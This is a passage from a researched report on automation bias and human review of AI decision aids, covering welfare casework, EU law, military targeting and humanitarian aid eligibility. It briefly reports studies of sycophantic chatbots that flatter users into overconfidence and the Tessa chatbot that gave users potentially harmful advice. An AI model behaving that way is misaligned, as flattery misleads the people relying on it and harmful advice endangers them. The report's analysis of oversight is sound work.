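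People may learn more from experiencing an aid's failures than from being told about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, asked 24 people to supervise a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis. In the checking model, they had learned a more realistic value of r. With only 24 participants, the experiment provides little evidence of how many wrong diagnoses such training would prevent. An agency would need to choose its examples carefully. If trainees see ten failures in an hour from a system that fails once in 200 cases, they may start to reject good advice, or conclude after a few weeks without a failure that the training was unrealistic.

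### Judging first, pausing and planted errors

If anchoring is part of the problem, having officials decide before they see a system's answer should reduce their reliance on it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who chose ways to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals. Some decided first and then saw the advice of a simulated AI. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they asked for it. Taken together, these designs reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, compared with simply showing them the advice and an explanation, but people still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more.

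A pause takes much less time than a full judgement. Thirty seconds for each of 1,000 cases adds up to about eight hours. If a caseworker needs 30 minutes to assess a claim alone and 10 with the software, making her judge all 1,000 claims before seeing its recommendation would take at least 333 extra hours and use up all the time the software was supposed to save. An agency could ask for an independent judgement in a random tenth of cases, which would take about 33 extra hours. This would also show how often staff change their minds after seeing the system's answer, which can't be seen from the adherence rate.

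A pause helps only if people use it to think. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people without a time limit followed about as many of the assistant's wrong answers as people who had 30 seconds. An officer who waits half a minute but has no file to read has nothing to compare the risk score with.

Agencies can also plant known errors among real cases to test whether reviewers catch them. Airport security already does something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they missed one. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in only 1%.

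In the checking model, planted errors raise the error rate a reviewer faces. The official with the newer tool didn't check, because its error rate was 2% and checking was worthwhile only above 3.3%. Suppose her agency adds 20 false recommendations to 1,000 real ones, and missing a planted error is as bad for her as missing a real one. The error rate is now 40 in 1,020, or 3.9%, so she spends 170 hours checking everything and catches about 12 of the 20 real errors.

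Planting errors probably increases wrongful rejections too. In later experiments, Wolfe and his colleagues found that rarity mostly made people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to tell targets from harmless objects. If so, planting errors will make reviewers more willing to report errors, including where there are none. Judging a benefit claim is also quite different from searching a picture. An agency would also have to make sure that no planted refusal ever reached a real family.

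### Why explanations can backfire

Software can usually produce a plausible reason for a wrong answer as well as for a right one, so its explanations may not help a reviewer see where a recommendation went wrong. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and gives a convincing explanation in 90% of cases, whether it is right or wrong. A reviewer who reads a convincing explanation should still think there is an 80% chance that the system is right. If she becomes more confident, she will accept more wrong recommendations as well as more right ones. Her estimate should rise only if wrong answers come with convincing explanations less often than right ones do. If they did so 45% of the time, for example, it should rise to 89%.

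Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

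People do not reliably report whether explanations affect them. In research published by the US National Intelligence University (2023), participants said they relied more on an AI's advice when it came with more explanation, but their actual reliance did not increase.

Explanations help when they make a recommendation easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people had to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made verifying the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. A caseworker can check the note "refused because the March payslip shows €2,400" by opening the payslip. "Low risk because of stable housing and no recent incidents" gives an officer reasons to agree, but checking whether they justify the rating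 is almost as hard as making the prediction herself.

### The wording of a language model's answers

Language models write fluent explanations, and people treat fluency and length as signs of quality. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People became better at telling which answers were likely to be right when the wording reflected the model's own confidence.

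An AI system that states its uncertainty can also reduce reliance on its wrong answers. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubts such as the one in the title, people agreed with the system less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect. Such hedging is useful only if the system hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. If it attaches the same doubt to every answer, users will either reject good advice or learn to ignore the hedge.

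*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested other features in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The finding about sources fits the checking model, since sources make answers easier to check. The finding about contradictions is harder to apply, because nobody would design a system to contradict itself, and a better model may give wrong explanations that are consistent.

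A system can also present the evidence against its own answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si and colleagues, 2024), 80 people checked factual claims. Those who read a model's explanations were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance. It didn't make people significantly more accurate than the search engine did, presumably because they did worse on claims the model had explained correctly, which offset most of the gain.

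Flattery matters because an official may consult a chatbot after forming a view. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people who asked an AI about personal conflicts. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right, rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments didn't involve casework or test whether people follow wrong recommendations. But if a caseworker suspects a family of fraud and the software agrees because she sounded suspicious, she will mistake a repetition of her own view for a second opinion. The problem won't show up in user ratings, because people prefer the flattering answers.

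### What European law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

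These duties match the three parts of scrutiny fairly well, but the experiments suggest that awareness is the weakest of them. Kupfer's warning changed which pages people read but didn't improve their choices, and after Skitka's best training, students still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier make a related criticism, that the Act requires a system's makers to enable awareness, although much of the bias comes from the setting in which people use it. Makers can't change some parts of that setting, such as the length of a caseworker's queue.

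The Act goes further for software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if they work independently, but this gain could disappear if each relies on the other to catch mistakes. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the two-person requirement is considered disproportionate under the law.

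None of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

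Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with some exceptions. Where the exception is a contract or the person's consent, they can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. For years it was unclear how much a human had to do before a decision stopped being "solely" automated. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, warned that reviewers without enough time, context or skill might rubber-stamp the computer's output, and that some might follow it to reduce their own responsibility. European data protection authorities had advised that the reviewer needs the authority and competence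 to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. *Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness in European AI law, cites this judgment and one on airline passenger data as having established a legal link between fairness and human intervention.

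The judgment makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the output. But a bank or agency can "draw strongly" on a score because the score is good or because nobody reads the files, and the rate at which staff follow the score doesn't show which. If courts relied on that rate alone, an agency could protect itself by telling staff to override a few more cases, sensibly or not. Courts would learn more by examining what reviewers can see and whether they override the system more often when it is wrong.

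### Military commitments

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched, calls for states to train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias. It is not legally binding and does not specify what the training should cover or how to test whether it works. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises this declaration and similar ones as abstract, and warns that talk of "responsibility" may obscure states' existing duties under international law.

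One legal duty is to take all feasible precautions in an attack, including verifying that a target is military. Feasibility depends partly on how much time is available. Human Rights Watch argues that a military can't use a shortage of time as an excuse if it created the shortage by choosing a faster, AI-assisted method. This rule is more demanding than a duty to train people, because it concerns how many targets a commander asks her staff to review in a day. Human Rights Watch also wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until stronger safeguards exist. That would remove the risk of over-reliance in those decisions, along with any benefit the software brings to checking targets.

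Negotiations on autonomous weapons have gone further towards a formal text, but they mostly concern a different kind of system from those that advise officials. States have discussed these weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a group of government experts has drafted elements of a possible agreement. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group reports to a review conference in November 2026. As of early October that year, the text had no legal force and states could still change or reject it.

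Even if states adopt the agreement on autonomous weapons, it may not cover software that only recommends targets. An army could then comply with a strict agreement and still have an officer approve a list of recommended targets in seconds. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack without further human input, while a person has to act on a decision-support system's mistake, which automation bias makes them more likely to do. Blanchard and Bruun note that the distinction can blur in practice, and that decision-support systems affect more stages of planning an attack. They think the similarities and differences could justify adding these systems to the existing talks, starting separate talks, or taking no specific approach, so the choice depends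 on political will.

### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies and claims that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies therefore, in his view, give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial tools and to blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision on what to strike is the kind of statement Green has in mind.

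The most direct test of Green's first claim is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 members of the public did timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. Then 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

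About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. On their own, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic AI. So telling trained staff exactly how a system was biased did not stop it from influencing them. The fair AI did not reduce discrimination by nationality. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), says human oversight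 alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that they found algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Both descriptions can be partly right, because people can ignore a system in most cases and still make more discriminatory decisions overall under its influence. A low adherence rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a biased system is harmless.

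The evidence for aversion is weaker than it looks because the systems appear to have been trained on the same 528 people participants chose between, which would have made the systems unrealistically accurate. The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate data for testing. Their analysis also found that participants' preferences influenced their choices equally with or without an AI. Their conclusion that participants followed the generic AI more when it matched their preferences therefore isn't evidence that the AI made prejudice worse.

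Participants also had a reason to accept the discrimination. The generic systems were more accurate than the fair ones (about 92% compared with 85% in lending), and participants were paid for choosing applicants who performed well. The 13 participants interviewed put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. If a rule relies on reviewers to correct a biased system, they have to work against their employer's incentives. Prohibiting the agency from using the biased system would be simpler.

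The experiment therefore supports Green's first claim for discrimination of this kind. It doesn't test his second claim, that oversight rules help governments adopt bad tools. To test that, researchers would need to know which tools governments would have abandoned without such rules, and nobody has a record of those decisions.

### What reviewers can add

The best reply to Green is that some reviewers do catch errors. Staff on the Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline avoided most of the omission errors that a software fault could have caused. They had heard the call, could open the original records and were allowed to disagree. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment couldn't speak to applicants or look up other records. They saw six characteristics of each person, all of which the generic AI also used. The fair AI left out gender and nationality, so its users had only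 those two extra facts, and acting on them would have been discrimination. In interviews, the professionals said they were most useful when they could judge a person's specific situation. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions turned out.

The evidence supports a narrower rule on human review than most laws contain. In-Mind's research summary *Human oversight of AI* says people working with an AI rarely do better than the AI alone, and can introduce errors into output that was accurate or fair. This is to be expected when reviewers have no extra information. Adding such reviewers takes time and may well reduce accuracy. If an agency can't give its reviewers extra information, time to use it and permission to disagree, it has to decide whether the tool is good enough to run without them, and shouldn't use it if it isn't.

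Accountability and empathy are also reasons to involve a person, and *Better together* includes both in its idea of fairness. A claimant may reasonably want someone to listen to her and take responsibility for the answer, even if that person changes few decisions. An agency that involves a reviewer for these reasons should say so, and not present the reviewer as protection against the system's errors.

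Organisations also have more control over these conditions than individual reviewers do. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that productivity targets and scarce time can make it rational for people to rely on software, so the problem isn't only psychological. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws a similar lesson from three case studies and recommends that organisations regularly review their policies as the technology changes. It adds that mishaps can happen even where such efforts succeed, especially when users are under stress.

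Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence, open to public review, that the proposed oversight works. The Parliament Magazine similarly calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. An agency could run a simple test by giving its own staff 1,000 old cases under their normal workload, with known errors in 100 of the recommendations. If they caught 60, their true detection rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. The agency would also count how many of the 900 good recommendations they rejected, and compare their results with those of a group working without the software to see whether it helped at all. Because errors would be much more common than in ordinary work, and staff might know they were being tested, the results would probably overstate their usual performance.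 If they still did badly, the agency would have good reason not to rely on them to catch errors.

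## Relief and aid eligibility in armed conflict

An agency can test its reviewers on old cases only if it knows which decisions were wrong. In a war, officials who decide where food goes, or who may collect it, often never find out whether their decisions were right. There is also little research on these officials. Lewis and Wiheba (2026) write in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* that relatively few public examples appear to involve states relying extensively on AI for humanitarian work. The evidence is mostly legal analysis and reports by aid practitioners. These can identify the mistakes that software might cause and the duties of the people who should catch them, but they can't show how often officials defer to a wrong recommendation.

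### What the law requires

Lewis and Wiheba, of Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict, focus on two duties under international humanitarian law. They draw on the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 and the two Additional Protocols of 1977.

One rule requires the states it binds to facilitate the rapid and unimpeded passage of humanitarian relief and to protect the people and supplies involved. An officer who holds a food convoy for a week because software wrongly marked the road as dangerous is impeding relief, even if she meant to protect the drivers.

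The other duty is to provide relief without adverse distinction, which means without discriminating on grounds such as ethnicity, religion or politics. Giving more food to people in greater need is allowed. It is less clear whether it counts as adverse distinction when a system wrongly turns away one ethnic group more often than another without anyone intending it. Lewis and Wiheba don't settle this, but they list whether an exclusion amounts to adverse distinction among the judgements an official may have to make.

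### Cognitive agency

Both duties require officials to think as well as act, since nobody can direct food to the hungriest people without first working out who they are. Lewis and Sweeney (2025), in *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, build a legal framework on this observation. They argue that only humans can carry out a state's duties under IHL, and that those humans must exercise what they call cognitive agency. This has three parts:

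- The official acts conscientiously, meaning that she is aware of the duty.
- She acts intentionally, meaning that she sets out to fulfil the duty in good faith.
- She ensures that somebody or something performs each mental task the duty requires to a sufficient standard.

The third part allows officials to use software. A program might estimate how many people are hungry while the official remains responsible for how the state uses the estimate. Lewis and Sweeney even suggest that officials arguably ought to rely on some well-tested tools, such as those that give a fuller picture of where civilians are. But an official who approves a program's output without scrutinizing it isn't exercising cognitive agency.

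They anticipate the objections that existing law may not reserve these duties for humans and that AI may come to perform some of the mental tasks better than people do. They reply that performing a task well is different from being responsible for a legal duty, and that they found no state claiming a machine could hold that responsibility. They concede that the absence of such claims doesn't prove states agree with them, and that cognitive agency isn't a recognised legal term.

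A more practical difficulty is that automation bias often affects conscientious people acting in good faith. The medical students who opened the right drug reference and still acted on a false alert presumably knew they should avoid harming the patient. Only the requirement of a sufficient standard would cover their mistake, and Lewis and Sweeney say the standard depends on the duty concerned. A state that adopted the framework would still have to decide, for example, how many wrongful refusals of food its reviewers must catch.

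The framework also concerns state responsibility, which is separate from individual guilt. When an officer honestly trusts a bad forecast, her state may have breached its duty even if she committed no crime.

Lewis and Wiheba apply the framework to humanitarian work through five considerations:

1. Which legal duties and humanitarian aims are involved?
2. What mental tasks do those duties require?
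3. What part would AI play in those tasks, and how influential would its output be in practice?
4. Would relying on AI support or undermine the humanitarian purpose?
5. Could the responsible human still understand, evaluate and challenge the output, and take responsibility for the decision?

Most discussion of automation bias starts with how well people review a system's recommendations. But a system can defeat the purpose of relief even if its reviewers are excellent, for example by frightening people away from food.

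### A liaison officer with a forecast

In the first of Lewis and Wiheba's two hypothetical cases, fighting has displaced hundreds of thousands of people. A liaison officer coordinates relief with an impartial aid organisation, and her government is considering whether she may use a machine-learning model that forecasts hunger, predicts where people will move and identifies delivery routes. Lewis and Wiheba ask whether she would treat its output as background information, as a presumptive recommendation or as the decision itself.

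Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid official has 60 trucks for three regions. A model forecasts 30,000 hungry people in the north, 20,000 in the centre and 10,000 in the south, which suggests sending 30, 20 and 10 trucks. But the model relies partly on mobile phone data, and fighting has cut off most of the southern network. The south actually has 25,000 hungry people, so it should get 20 of the 60 trucks if they are divided in proportion to need.

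| How she treats the forecast | What happens if she does nothing | What she has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Background | No trucks leave | Whether her other sources are independent of the model |
| Presumption | Trucks follow the forecast | Whether people who know it is wrong can reach her in time |
| Decision | Trucks follow the forecast, and objections can't change it | Before adopting it, how the model performs in each region and when to stop using it |

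If the forecast is only background information, she might compare it with reports from southern clinics about malnourished children. She would need to ask where the aid organisation got its figures, because if it used the same model, its figures would repeat the same error and appear to confirm the forecast. She could still anchor on the figure of 10,000 and raise it only to 15,000.

If the forecast is a presumption, someone has to give the official a reason to depart from it. This puts the south at a disadvantage, because the broken phone network that skewed the forecast also makes it harder for people there to object. She would have to look for evidence from places she is no longer hearing from.

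When a forecast triggers aid automatically, checking it on the day is too late to change the decision, so whoever approves the model has to scrutinise it beforehand. Coppi (2026) describes a peacetime example in *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, is piloting a system in which flood forecasts trigger payments before the water arrives. This could save people time, but it leaves little opportunity to correct a forecast that misses a village.

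The officer can treat a forecast as a presumption even when the government calls it background information. If she has ten minutes to allocate the trucks and must justify in writing any departure from the model's figures, those figures become the default. The middle column of the table is therefore a better guide to the model's role than the official label.

Route advice creates a further problem because some of its errors are easier to see than others. If the model wrongly calls a road safe and somebody attacks the convoy, everyone will know. If it wrongly calls the road dangerous, the trucks stay put and people go hungry in a place few outsiders can reach, so the error may go unnoticed. An officer who fears blame will therefore be quicker to override "safe" than "dangerous". A "dangerous" rating would also protect the officer from blame for stopping relief, much as a recommendation may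 have protected Kentucky's judges from blame for releasing people. An officer who wanted to stop relief for other reasons could use the rating as an excuse.

### Face recognition at an aid site

In the other hypothetical case, some people are collecting aid twice while others get none. Officials propose using an application that scans each person's face and compares it with a database of people registered for relief. The application reports a match, a non-match or an uncertain result. An official reviews non-matches and uncertain results, which are both called flags here for simplicity.

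Suppose that 200,000 people come for food, of whom 198,000 are eligible and 2,000 are impostors. The application wrongly fails to match 2% of the eligible people and catches 95% of the impostors. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 3,960 | 194,040 |
| Impostors | 1,900 | 100 |

The application classifies 98% of the people it scans correctly, but about 68% of its flags are wrong (3,960 out of 5,860) because impostors are rare, as enemy missiles were for the Patriot crews. An official who has heard that the application is 98% accurate could easily think that a flagged person is almost certainly an impostor.

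If officials uphold 90% of flags, for eligible people and impostors alike, they refuse 3,564 eligible people and 1,710 impostors. They clear the other 396 eligible people who were flagged. Since they also accept every match, their adherence rate is 99.7%.

Whether 90% is too high depends on what else officials know and how harmful each mistake is. If an official knows nothing about a flagged person except the flag, the odds are about 2.1 to 1 that he is eligible. She should refuse him only if feeding an impostor is more than twice as bad as turning away somebody entitled to food. That judgment is hard to defend when people are starving, unless impostors are taking so much food that others get none.

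An official who refuses aid to a woman flagged by an application, despite her valid ration card and a neighbour who vouches for her, is probably showing automation bias. If the official has been ordered to refuse everyone the application flags, the fault lies with the orders. An official who has five seconds per person and no cards or neighbours to consult can't do much better than guess, and her government should keep that in mind when it claims that a human reviews every refusal.

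The invented 2% is plausible. Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances* reports that in an internal test by the software company Innovatrics, its algorithm failed to recognise between 0.28% and 3.61% of genuine matches, depending on the photographs and how much the company compressed them. But the test used visa and identity-card photographs, and those in a database of displaced people may be worse.

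Combining 2% with catching 95% of impostors may also be optimistic. Innovatrics set its algorithm to make one false match in a million comparisons. At that setting, an impostor compared with all 198,000 records would have about an 18% chance of matching somebody, assuming independent comparisons. Catching 95% of impostors would take a stricter setting, which would turn away more eligible people. Comparing each face only with the record on the person's ration card would largely avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help people who had lost their cards.

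Lewis and Wiheba warn about unequal error rates and incomplete databases. An average error rate of 2% could combine a 1% rate for nine-tenths of the eligible people with an 11% rate for the rest, who might be older people or members of one ethnic group. The total would still be 3,960 false flags, but 2,178 of them would fall on a tenth of the eligible people. An official who sees one person at a time is unlikely to notice this disparity. She may also see people whom nobody registered, perhaps because they fled before the registration team came. They may need food as much as anyone else, but the application will correctly find no match for them in the database, however accurate its face recognition becomes.

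### Why wrongful refusals go unseen

If an official gives a ration to an impostor, an auditor may later find it missing. Wrongful refusals are harder to detect because the record shows a non-match and a refusal whether the person was eligible or an impostor. Unless somebody investigates, the agency may count all 5,274 refusals as prevented fraud, although only 1,710 of them were.

Complaints would correct this only if people made them and somebody listened. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Ethical AI use and decision-making in humanitarian work*, a guide for practitioners, warns that affected people often have no way to challenge or correct AI outputs about them. A woman refused aid may not know that software was involved. She may have lost the documents that would prove her case, be afraid to argue with soldiers, or have left to look for food elsewhere. If 5% of the wrongly refused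 people complained successfully, the agency would learn of 178 mistakes among 5,274 refusals and conclude that about 3% were wrong, when the true figure is 68%.

Surveys can have the same gap. If an agency asks only people who collected food whether the system worked well, it leaves out those who went home without any. These people are like the detained defendants in the bail records, except that the agency could in principle find some of them and ask.

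Forecasts have this problem too. If aid reaches a region where the model predicted hunger and hunger doesn't follow, either the forecast was wrong or the aid worked. If the model misses hunger in a region and no one visits, the hunger may go unrecorded, and a later model trained on those records could miss it again. Feedback can also be slow. The Danish Refugee Council has tested a model that, according to Lewis and Sweeney, reportedly predicts the number of displaced people one to three years ahead. An officer who used such a forecast might move to another post before anyone knew whether it was right.

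Some people also stay away from aid before any system can refuse them. In 2025, the US-backed Gaza Humanitarian Foundation began distributing food outside the usual UN system. It said there would be "no eligibility requirements", but Global Voices' *A new aid regime for Gaza* (2025) cites reports that Israeli soldiers would vet recipients with face recognition. Biometric Update's *Israel seeks funding for plan to require facial recognition* reports that the United Nations condemned the plan. *The Cost of Aid* (Southey, 2025) describes accusations that the foundation made people hand over personal data through supposedly voluntary booking tools and undergo biometric screening.

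These reports and accusations don't show that face recognition ever determined who received food, but Hamas's warnings about biometric screening kept many people away when the sites opened in May, according to Arab News' *US-backed aid group begins Gaza operations* (2025). A 55-year-old man quoted in Dawn's *Palestinians storm aid centres despite concerns over checks* said that he and his children were hungry but he was afraid to go. His reasons included Hamas's instruction not to go and his belief that the company belonged to Israel, so screening doesn't explain all of his fear. Doctors Without Borders' *Palestine* says the foundation closed within six months amid continual violence at its sites.

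People who stay away don't appear in a site's error rate, and better review of the flags wouldn't bring them back. Israeli officials told reporters that one advantage of the new system was that it could be used to exclude anyone connected with Hamas. A system with that purpose differs from Lewis and Wiheba's hypothetical one, in which the worst mistake at the site is a wrongful non-match. If soldiers compare faces with a list of suspects, a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. Lewis and Wiheba raise this danger in their fourth consideration, where they note that biometric data could expose people to surveillance, targeting or detention.

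### What aid organisations report

Some staff at aid organisations already work with similar tools. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that develops such tools, surveyed 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories for *How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (2025). Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* reports that in 2025, 93% of respondents had used AI tools and 22% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. In a follow-up in January 2026, 95% were using AI.

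These percentages measure use, not reliance, and somebody who uses a chatbot every day may check everything it writes. The percentages may also be too high, because people who use AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. Most of the use has little to do with deciding who gets food. Devex's *The AI skills global development professionals need in 2026* reports that it is concentrated in reviewing documents, translating and supporting daily operations. The academy's ethics guide says that aid workers also use AI to support decisions about who receives assistance, but doesn't say how often.

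Coppi, who drew on 70 interviews for the digital rights group Access Now, found that most of the systems he mapped were still experiments or pilots. Forecasting was more mature, but interviewees said organisations had not yet integrated it effectively into their decisions. For now, organisations may under-use forecasts as often as they over-rely on them.

Coppi also found that organisations often acquire AI through updates to software they already have, so staff may not know they are using it. He gives the example of Tessa, a chatbot that began under another name as a prototype for displaced young people in Lebanon and was later adopted by an American eating disorder charity. Tessa gave pre-written answers until the company that made it added generative AI, after which it gave some users potentially harmful advice. The charity says nobody told it about the change, while the company says its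 contract allowed the upgrade. After an update like this, a user may unknowingly rely on an outdated estimate of the tool's error rate.

The most detailed account of errors, Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm*, comes from the makers of the tool it describes. Data Friendly Space built the tool, GANNET SituationHub, to summarise information about crises. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, it took in government propaganda that resembled ordinary crisis reports. The Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed the propaganda during a manual review, and staff removed it. In another case, the tool cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar one about Cameroon.

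The tool also repeatedly combined information on Gaza and the West Bank. Suppose that 90% of people need food in a region of 2 million, and 20% need it in a region of 3 million. The combined figure of 48% is correct but far from the rate in either region. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic would not notice the problem unless she knew that the two regions needed separate figures. Staff eventually reconfigured the tool to report on smaller areas.

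These examples show that people with local knowledge can catch errors that the software can't, much as the child-welfare hotline staff did. But Mahanta and Johnson report only errors that somebody caught, so their account can't show how many others got through. They also warn that reviewers who don't understand a tool's limits may become "passive validators".

Funding cuts may make careful review harder. Biometric Update reports that UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, uses iris scans or other biometrics in more than 95 countries and has fewer staff registering people after deep funding cuts in 2025. The agency plans to use face recognition for some remote checks on families. A remote check saves a journey, but it may also mean that no neighbour or local colleague is there to explain why a face didn't match.

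### The case for using AI

Human processes that would replace a flawed system are usually flawed too. Officials working without software also miss villages, lose lists, favour relatives and turn away people they distrust. Lewis and Wiheba accept that AI could reveal overlooked needs, direct relief faster and more accurately, and make its administration more consistent. Speed can matter more than precision in a famine, where a forecast that is often wrong but arrives a month early may save more people than an accurate survey that arrives too late.

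Consistency is also valuable. Software applies the same threshold to a stranger and to the site manager's cousin, and nobody can bribe it at the gate. The American study in which an algorithm outperformed most bail judges gives this argument some support.

Software could give staff more time for difficult cases. The table compares three ways of running the hypothetical aid site. It assumes that checking papers by hand takes three minutes per person and wrongly excludes 1% of eligible people, and that a face scan takes ten seconds.

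| | Staff hours | Eligible people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check everyone's papers by hand | 10,000 | 1,980 |
| Face scan, one-minute review that upholds 90% of flags | 653 | 3,564 |
| Face scan, 20-minute interview that clears 90% of eligible people flagged | 2,509 | 396 |

With proper interviews, the application refuses a fifth as many eligible people as the manual check and takes a quarter of the time, which is a strong reason to want it. With a cursory review, it saves even more time but refuses nearly twice as many people as the manual check. Both versions use the same software and have a human in the loop, so a government couldn't find out which one it was getting by testing the software's accuracy. A government under pressure to cut costs would also have an obvious reason to drift from proper interviews to cursory reviews.

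The table leaves out the people who would avoid a face scan and the risk of data misuse. These objections are usually weaker for forecasts, because a model can estimate regional hunger without identifying anyone. Aggregate data can still reveal where a vulnerable group is staying, but on balance the case for using AI is stronger for finding where people need help than for deciding who receives food.

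### Which earlier findings apply

The calculation about people wrongly flagged applies wherever impostors are rare, because it doesn't depend on psychology. The evidence on what reviewers need also seems likely to apply to aid decisions. An aid official who can question a family and phone the registration team is much like the hotline staff, while one who sees only a red light on a tablet is closer to the recruiters who had no useful information beyond the AI's own inputs, or worse off.

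Findings about fear of blame probably apply here too, but whether that fear leads officials to follow or override the algorithm depends on what their superiors punish. Where donors demand proof that aid is not being lost to fraud, officials have a reason to uphold the algorithm's flags. Officials may instead approve everyone if their commander's main worry is a riot at the gate.

It is less clear how far research on complacency applies. Matches at the aid site would almost always be right, so officials would probably stop checking them closely, with little harm. Flags would usually be wrong, and officials who discovered this would presumably start to distrust them. But they may never discover it, because the people who could tell them have gone home. Without that feedback, officials could keep trusting flags that experience would otherwise have taught them to distrust.

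The percentages from the experiments shouldn't be applied to aid sites at all. None of the participants faced a hungry crowd, and they might behave quite differently if they did.

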